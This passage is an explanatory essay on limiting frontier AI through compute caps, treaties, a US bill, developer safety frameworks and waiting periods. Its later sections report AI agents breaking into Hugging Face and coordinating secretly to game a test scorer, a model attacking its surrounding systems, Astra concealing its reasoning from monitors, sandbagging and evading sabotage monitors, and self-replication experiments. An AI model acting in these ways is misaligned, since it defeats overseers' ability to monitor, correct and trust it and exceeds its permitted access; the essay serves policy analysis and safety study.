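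To put the limits in place, the US government would first ask companies to halt any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It would then negotiate with China and other countries that can make advanced chips to create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency, in discussion with member states, could lower the limit to make up for better algorithms. It could also raise the limit if that seemed safe, and Aguirre suggests provable guarantees of safety as the standard. The limit is therefore fixed only for developers, who can't earn an exemption by passing a test, while governments can change it for everyone.

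### Rules for systems below the limit

Aguirre doesn't think these two limits are enough. He expects developers could still build general AI powerful enough to disrupt a society unless the limits were very low. He would regulate systems below the limits according to three properties. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks without much human oversight. Generality is a wide range of uses, including ones the developer didn't train for. Intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best, or across a broad range of tasks if the system is general.

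| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, and features such as a permanent off-switch |
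| RT-4 | Above either limit on computation | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aguirre counts AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4 as strong only in generality. The furniture maker's agent would be in RT-2 if it ran on a general-purpose model and placed orders by itself. If the firm switched to a model that worked at the level of human experts, the agent would move up to RT-3. Taking away its company card wouldn't move it back down, because a system counts as autonomous if someone could easily make it act alone.

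Regulators need time to set up such tiers. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Until then, he would rely on liability. Anyone harmed by a system strong in all three properties could claim damages without proving that the developer was at fault, and all the companies responsible would share the liability. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it used less than a tenth of the permitted computation.

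Aguirre hopes companies facing these risks would choose not to build fully general, autonomous systems until they could control them. Liability might well discourage a company from selling a system that loses its customers' money, but it is a poor deterrent against a catastrophe that leaves no working courts to enforce it. Aguirre himself says regulation has to take over for large-scale harm.

### An agreement that also restricts research

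In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose restricting research as well as computation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that sets thresholds, measured in FLOP, to limit the scale of AI training. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Member states would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe. The restrictions would last until AI development could continue without risking extinction, instability between states or malicious use.

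Restricting research addresses a weakness of Aguirre's plan. If someone publishes a method that trains the same model with a tenth of the operations, every limit on computation becomes ten times looser, and the method can't be withdrawn. But research is harder to inspect than chips, because a small team can develop a better training method and test it on a few machines. The same method may also serve a translation program and a superintelligence equally well, so someone has to judge what the research is for. The agreement then loses some of the clarity that makes a fixed limit attractive.

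Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it today. They add that advances in AI or in ways of developing it could make the agreement less effective, and that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which would put a fixed limit on AI capability into law. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. It would also pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would begin at once and end when a new federal department was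 fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

People who broke the bill's rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate. The bill is unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. The campaign group ControlAI drafted a similar British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. It is also unlikely to pass, because private members' bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons note in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

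The American bill bans any AI system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most domains. The second covers systems that could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

The sponsors compare AI with human performance in two different ways. In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would ban a system that matched human performance but never exceeded it. In the press release, as in Stan's account of the bill's text, a system has to exceed human performance, so the same system would be legal unless it could destroy or disempower humanity. Without the summary's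 phrase about modification, a developer could argue that a model falls short of the definition because it lacks a tool or a few days of extra training that any buyer could supply.

The bill's numerical threshold applies only to the temporary pause, and an inspector can check whether a training run used 10²⁵ operations. The permanent ban relies on the two verbal definitions, which make it harder to determine whether a system has crossed the limit.

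### Recognising superintelligence before anyone builds it

To enforce a ban on development, a regulator has to identify projects that would produce a superintelligence before they succeed. Under the bill, the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. That may be too late, since a system able to disempower humanity could presumably stop officials from deleting it.

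The comparison with human performance is the easier one to test, at least on a finished model. The regulator could give the same tasks to the model and to people, but it would first have to choose the people. A model that knows more contract law than the average adult may know less than a contract lawyer. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a domain. Suppose it lists ten, and the model outperforms people in five, including mathematics. The model is legal because it doesn't lead in most domains. If the regulator splits mathematics into algebra and geometry and the model outperforms people in both, the same model leads in six domains out of eleven and is illegal.

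A regulator can't test a model before it is trained. It could test smaller models and extrapolate, but this works only if abilities improve smoothly with size. It could also test the large model at intervals during training and stop the run if the scores came too close to the limit. The intervals would have to be short, and the limit would need a margin for abilities the model might gain later from better tools or more computing time per answer.

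No one can test an AI system's power to destroy humanity. The best a regulator could do is test, in a sealed environment, the skills that a takeover might require, such as breaking into computers, designing a pathogen or avoiding shutdown. Someone would then have to judge which combination of skills is "sufficient", and the answer would depend on the system's permissions and the resistance it met. The same model might overthrow a government whose ministries have poor computer security but fail against one that keeps paper records and armed guards. The definition covers only capabilities, so officials would have to make their own assumptions about permissions and resistance.

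The bill has a more practical test for systems that fall short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. Testers can look for each of these abilities in an existing model, and a regulator could act on the results long before the model exceeded human performance in most domains. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

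But a ban on precursors could cover existing AI systems. A model that bluffs in a card game deceives people, and a coding agent that repairs the program it runs in modifies its own functions. The sponsors themselves say that AI can already automate research to build smarter AI. If the department read the list broadly, it might have to forbid systems that companies already sell. A narrower reading would require thresholds for how much deception or self-modification is too much, and the bill would then work much like the rules for managed development that Aguirre keeps separate from his prohibition. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

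The department would also see companies' plans before development begins. A company can state in its plan how many chips it will use and for how long, and inspectors can check both. But no one can tell from the plan what the resulting model will be able to do.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, avoids the problem with a legal presumption. If someone develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation from its agency, the parties are to assume that the aim is superintelligence. Nobody has to prove what the system could do or what its developer intended. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it also covers some harmless projects and works only if the limits are set at the right level.

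### How better algorithms loosen the limit

The main objection to a limit on computation is that it doesn't stay in the right place. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If an improvement cuts the computation needed by a factor of r each year, then after t years a limit of L operations allows what once took:

L × rᵗ

If the limit is 10²⁵ operations and r = 3, then after three years of progress developers can legally build, under the same rule, a system that would have taken 10²⁵ × 3 × 3 × 3, or 2.7 × 10²⁶, operations when the rule came into force. That is 27 times the limit.

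The result depends heavily on the rate. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. He warns that if the most capable systems improved equally fast, a limit on computation would not be useful for long. The other rates in this table are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range.

| Yearly improvement | What 10²⁵ operations allow after three years | Limit needed after three years to stand still |
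|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 16 times | 4.1 × 10²⁸ | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10³⁰ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

If efficiency improves 2.5 times a year, it takes five years for 10²⁵ operations to achieve what 10²⁷ did at the start. If it improves 60 times a year, it takes less than 14 months, and a legislature could spend longer than that debating a bill to set the limit.

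No single rate of progress applies to all of AI. A training method that helps with image recognition may do little for long-term planning, and an improvement found on small models may disappear on large ones. The rate also depends on which computation people count. A small model trained on a large one's answers may match last year's best system after a tiny training run, which looks like rapid progress if only that run is counted. Aguirre's rules also count the large model's computation, so much of that apparent progress disappears. A limit that uses his method should therefore weaken more slowly than one that counts only the final run.

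A limit might also change how quickly efficiency improves. Companies that couldn't train larger models would have a strong reason to put their best researchers to work on efficiency. But they would have fewer large experiments to learn from, and an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose would forbid some of the research. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

### More thinking without more training

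A developer can also get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer before it answers, so that it can try several approaches, check its work and start again. This doesn't change the training total, so a rule based only on training, like the bill's pause, applies equally to a model that answers in a second and a copy that works on the problem for a week.

Aguirre's limits cover reasoning at run time but allow a great deal of it. Suppose a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and normally uses 10¹⁵ FLOP on an answer. If the developer lets it use 10²⁰ instead, it does 100,000 times as much computation for that answer, but its total under Aguirre's method rises by only 0.001%. The model could use 99 times its training computation on one answer before its total reached 10²⁷. The speed limit would make this take almost four months but wouldn't prevent it.

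A regulator could set a separate, much lower limit on the computation per answer. It would then have to decide where one answer ends and the next begins, which is hard for an agent that works on a project for weeks and takes notes. Aguirre's method adds up the computation for the whole chain of outputs until a person makes a significant change. But a person who reads the notes every evening and rewrites a paragraph might restart the count.

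### Lowering the limit every year

When better algorithms weaken a limit, the usual proposal is to lower it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the agency can divide the limit by three each year, so that developers can't build more capable systems than before. The agency Aguirre proposes would have the power to do this.

After three years at that rate, the limit would have fallen from 10²⁵ to 3.7 × 10²³ operations. Using Aguirre's figures for the H100, 1,000 chips could do that much in about four days, so the agency would have to watch many companies that it could previously ignore. If the limit instead fell by a factor of 16 each year, a single chip could reach the new limit in about a month, and if it fell by a factor of 60, in 13 hours. A rule that at first covered a few giant data centres would then apply to anyone who owned one good chip. Aguirre also cites a finding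 that the cost of the same chip performance has fallen by about 30% a year, and he expects a compute limit to catch smaller and smaller clusters and eventually perhaps individual chips. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance, which would grow with the number of people inspected.

The agency would also have to estimate the rate correctly. If it assumed a factor of three and the true factor was six, developers could do twice as much as the agency intended after one year and eight times as much after three. If it made the opposite mistake, the limit would be eight times too strict after three years and would stop useful work for no gain in safety. Every yearly revision would be a technical dispute in which one side had a great deal of money. Companies also know more than the agency about their own algorithms and have a reason to keep improvements secret.

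Lowering the limit does not affect models that already exist. A company that legally trained a model in the first year could keep improving it with better tools and longer reasoning, while a newcomer would need the newest methods to train an equal model from scratch. The agency could order the company to delete the model, but then every business that used it, including the furniture maker, would lose a tool that was legal when they adopted it.

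A limit on what a model can do, such as a maximum test score or OpenAI's perplexity measure, would not weaken as algorithms improve, because the improvement would show up in the result. However, a regulator can measure the result only once there is a model to test, and a developer can reach the limit by accident in the middle of a training run. Inspectors can calculate the amount of computation in advance from the number of chips and the hours they will run, but how capable a model that amount can produce changes every year. A regulator could combine the two by using a compute limit to decide who may start training and test scores to decide who has to stop.

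Aguirre accepts that limits on computation will become harder to maintain and may one day become irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate by risk or capability instead. He argues that the limits would still provide valuable time.

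## Raising the limit step by step as safeguards are proven

A limit on computation gives safety researchers more time, but the time is useful only if they have models worth studying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says this is why a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and could do little deception or hacking. Slowing down to work on their alignment felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

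People who share this view would let developers build more capable systems one step at a time, as long as they first prove that the safeguards for each step work.

### The case for conditional growth

The furniture maker could treat its purchasing agent this way. It sets the card limit at $500 and checks the first hundred orders. It finds that the agent misreads delivery charges, fixes the problem and raises the limit to $5,000. The firm gets its timber at every stage and discovers mistakes while they are cheap. If it kept the limit at $500, it would never learn whether the agent could handle a higher one.

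The benefits of continuing to develop AI could be very large. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The argument about evidence is a better reason to work near the present limit than to raise it. If current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", as Amodei puts it, researchers could study them for years before needing new ones. Amodei partly agrees, since he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

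A safeguard that works at one level may fail at the next. If a model places a hundred honest orders at $500, that is weak evidence about how a later model will behave when it can forge a convincing invoice. The most informative test of a safeguard uses the model it is meant to control, so developers can't run it until they have built that model.

### How a developer's safety framework works

Large AI developers have turned conditional growth into company rules called safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has four steps:

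1. OpenAI sets a threshold by describing something a model might do that would raise the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
2. It tests the model. Automated tests come first, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed the threshold. Experts can then investigate further, for example with trials in a biology laboratory.
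3. It chooses safeguards and decides how well each one has to work. Some are for malicious users, and others are for a model that causes harm by itself.
4. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The company's top leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The testers try to find out how dangerous the model can be. They use a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, and they give it the best available supporting software, because an attacker might be able to get both. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after it has been trained.

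OpenAI has two thresholds in each area it tracks. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open new routes.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
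| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Does AI research at a superhuman level, or produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

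OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. For all three Critical thresholds, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks with different labels. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. This is roughly the same division as OpenAI's High and Critical. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability level" for any point where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. A Google model at a "critical" level may therefore be no more dangerous than an OpenAI model at High.

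The thresholds are the most precise part of OpenAI's framework. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't set a numerical limit on the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group also uses its overall judgement, not test scores alone, to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### How OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of surprising test results. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

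During an earlier test of hacking skills, agents running on other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. A trigger threshold has the same weakness, because the developer brings in stronger safeguards only after noticing that a model may have crossed it.

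OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was still on hold. New detectors checked the model's internal activity at every step and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computation needed for the work it covered by about 20%.

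OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as the company's first Critical model and described the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during it. In trials led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

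OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to get access within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity features at first.

The threshold delayed Astra, made it more expensive to run and restricted who could use its most dangerous skills, but did not make it less capable. In effect, OpenAI responded to a rise in capability by limiting permissions, which works only as long as the restrictions hold. The company's own tests suggest that the restrictions had improved but could still be bypassed. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That refusal rate would not be enough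 by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters and can ban accounts, so this calculation overstates the danger from any one attacker.

The tests of Astra's own behaviour gave better results. OpenAI ran simulated hacking tests in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It is better at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes got certain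 kinds of sabotage past the monitors, though OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to evade monitoring in these tests. Even so, the results make good behaviour in other tests somewhat less reassuring, because a model that can hide poor intentions may pass a test that a model worse at hiding them would fail.

The threshold did not stop development completely either. The 2025 framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards for a Critical model. In August, OpenAI wrote stricter controls within days, paused the work that fell short of them and let some of the rest go ahead. That may well have been sensible, but the company was writing the standard while developing the model it applied to. OpenAI also set the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it and judged its own safeguards good enough for release.

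On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety documentation. The same model can gain permissions and influence through such agents without crossing any capability threshold.

### OpenAI's two principles for superintelligence

OpenAI's proposals of 30 November would extend this approach to the whole industry. The first principle is a rising limit on superintelligence, and the second is capability thresholds. OpenAI wants common standards so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind a careless one. The standards would have to suit different technical approaches, and OpenAI accepts that applying them will take some judgement.

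The proposal doesn't specify the number for the first threshold, the penalty for crossing it without permission, or who would enforce it. Without these, companies could all endorse the principles and still disagree about whether a particular model broke them. The proposal is still more useful than a promise to be careful, because it specifies a measure, perplexity, and what developers should have to prove before the limit is raised.

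They would have to prove that people can monitor the model, which got harder between Sol and Astra. OpenAI doesn't say how monitorable a model has to be, so no one can tell whether Astra would have passed. A standard that required each model to be at least as easy to monitor as the one before would have stopped Astra, unless OpenAI had found another way to see what the model was doing.

The first principle is also ambiguous because its limits may rise as human capabilities grow. Suppose the rule lets an AI score 50% more than the best people on some set of tasks. If people score 100 unaided, the limit is 150. If they score 140 with an AI assistant and the rule counts that score, the limit becomes 210. That would allow a better assistant, which could raise the limit again. Unless the rule defines "people" as people working without AI, the limit could rise along with the systems it is supposed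 to restrain.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Amodei would put conditional growth into law. His principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and it can also block training or use inside the company.
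3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
5. A model that reaches certain levels of capability can't go into training or use unless safety and security have improved to match.

The fifth principle is the closest to OpenAI's thresholds. The important difference is that the second principle lets a government refuse permission, while under OpenAI's framework the company's leadership makes the final decision, even if the Safety Advisory Group objects. Amodei also covers models that never go on sale, which matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test.

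The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts they have enough force. He doesn't see how to specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one framework to satisfy California's law and another that it uses in practice. He also says AI companies haven't given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

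Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the same three principles and thinks the government should be able to block models. He expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is still poor, but he prefers those disputes to trusting companies to weigh risks they profit from.

### How much a waiting period would slow progress

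The fourth principle is Amodei's speed limit. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, to keep recursive self-improvement from running without human intervention or understanding. AI can't yet improve itself that way, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

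Suppose that each generation of models helps to build the next. If the wait is W days and building a model takes T days, the number of generations in a year is at most:

365 / (W + T)

| Wait | If building takes no time | If building takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A wait of 60 to 90 days between generations allows at most about four to six generations a year, but it doesn't limit how capable each one can be. If each generation were twice as capable as the last by some measure, capability would grow 16-fold in a year with four generations and 64-fold with six. It would grow by the same factor again the next year. Larger jumps between generations would speed up progress further without breaking the rule.

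The wait would still rule out some kinds of runaway progress. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress about every four weeks, sustained for several months. A company that needed each new model to build the next couldn't keep up that pace under a 60-day wait, but it could under a 14-day wait if it built each model in two weeks.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment and doesn't apply to safety and security research. Häggström calculates that if six more generations lead to an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, the waits would delay that AI by 84 days (6 × 14), assuming all progress stops during each wait. On the same assumptions, Amodei's legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

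Lifland's model gives a smaller effect for the legal wait. It predicts a median delay of about two months before AI can fully automate AI research, and three and a half to five months before it can do nearly all white-collar work. The 14-day wait delays these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Both estimates assume that companies keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland warns that the uncertainty is large. He also generously assumes that the legal wait covers every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it through many small improvements.

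Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He still thinks the 14-day experiment is worthwhile, partly as practice. Critics such as Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI think the waits are far too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Yoon says that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

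A waiting period is most useful when people use the time, for example to test the model. If evaluators need 45 days to do this properly, a 60-day wait lets them finish before the model starts work on its successor, but a 14-day wait doesn't. Lawmakers would also need to specify what happens if evaluators find a problem on day 59. They could apply Amodei's fifth principle and block further progress until the company has fixed the problem.

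### Limits that developers can revise

Critics complain that a safety framework doesn't really limit a company that can raise the limits itself by rewriting the document, and OpenAI's record gives them some support. The first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which the company described as a "living document", had a Critical threshold for persuasion, covering models that could convince almost anyone to act on certain beliefs. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, arguing that it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that other company policies would cover it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that many of the problems need a response from society, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking the risk.

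The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause, and it has similar freedom over its latest measures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for its next training run, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. The developer still believes the company moved something, because its share prospectus mentions a delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the dates, but they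 couldn't stop Anthropic from choosing new ones.

Defenders of revisable limits reply that a fixed limit would be set before the risks are well understood. OpenAI wrote its first framework in 2023, well before its models approached the capabilities that now worry it. It treated autonomy as a single risk. It later separated a model's ability to speed up AI research from its ability to carry out long tasks or copy itself, because the two need different tests. A permanent rule from 2023 would have kept the cruder category. Some revisions have also made the rules stricter, as when OpenAI added monitoring in August 2026.

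The reply justifies changing a limit when evidence improves, but not leaving the change to the company that profits from it. A rule could let developers tighten their limits immediately but require outside approval to loosen them. Under the same rule, the furniture maker's buyer could lower her card limit whenever she liked but would need the owner's signature to raise it. Amodei's proposal moves in this direction, since a company couldn't change a law by itself and legislators would have to change it in public.

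Outside approval works only if the outsiders can tell whether the safeguards are good enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can yet reliably determine what dangers a model might pose. Common Dreams reports their fear that case-by-case approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Lifland, who writes for the same organisation, would rather cap the computation that companies use for AI research. Such a cap doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is safe, but it would restrict companies equally, however good their safeguards were.

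## Why limited power may still be dangerous

OpenAI's framework applies its strictest safeguards only to models that cross a threshold, and a fixed limit leaves developers fairly free below it. Both approaches depend on some level of power being low enough to be safe. Those who doubt this argue that a system powerful enough to be useful is already powerful enough to do serious harm, though they don't claim that every AI system is dangerous.

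Limited power may still be dangerous for three reasons: a system may use a little power to gain more, many weak systems may act together, and some harms take very few actions. These risks need separate answers because a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

### Turning a little power into more

An AI system with limited power could use it to gain more. The furniture maker's card declines any order above $5,000, but the agent could spend $500 on a rented server and install a copy of itself there. The copy would have no card, but no clerk would check its invoices and no owner could switch it off. The power-seeking theorems suggest that such a step would serve many goals, though they don't show how likely training is to produce an agent that takes it.

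The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the skills a model would need to copy itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. The tests cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping the copy running. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

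These results come from controlled settings, and the UK AI Security Institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. If each of four stages had a 60% chance of success, a model would complete all four only 13% of the time. The best models also did worse on the later stages than on the early ones. The institute explains that a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't copy itself, but doing them all doesn't prove that it can, because it may still fail to put them together.

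In May 2026, Palisade Research reported an experiment in which AI agents broke into other computers and set up working copies of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4, tested in May 2025, succeeded about 5% of the time, and the later Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time (The Decoder). Palisade had deliberately made the target systems vulnerable, and real networks are often better protected (Euronews, 2026). The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an openly available model. After the first break-in, the attackers would therefore have been copies of Qwen, with only Qwen's skills.

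Palisade told its agents to copy themselves, so the experiment measured their ability to do it, not their inclination. By late 2025, the UK institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. But an AI with limited power may be dangerous even if it doesn't seek more. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals who use agents to automate known hacking methods. A criminal can supply the motive and pay for the first server. People may also gradually choose to give a system more influence.

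Growth can stall at any of these steps. Banks freeze accounts, cloud providers close them, and an agent that earns less than its server costs will soon lose the server. Most people who start with $5,000 and a laptop don't end up with much more. Limiting a system's starting resources is still not enough by itself, but that doesn't mean every system with access to money will become powerful.

### Many weak agents acting together

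The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is strong evidence that small powers can add up. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a service they could all use for ordinary work. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

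Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had never switched on. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they expected it to help the other agents.

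OpenAI gave no agent authority over the others, yet one became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents gathered information for the group even though they risked failing their own tasks by doing so. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time to work. A safety test of a single agent would have missed this.

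Limits on each agent have the same gap. If 700 companies each run a purchasing agent with a $5,000 limit, the agents can place $3.5 million of orders at once without breaking any rule. This is harmless if the orders are unrelated, but in July the agents' choices were closely connected. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Copies of the same model probably respond alike to the same message, so a message that persuades one may persuade hundreds.

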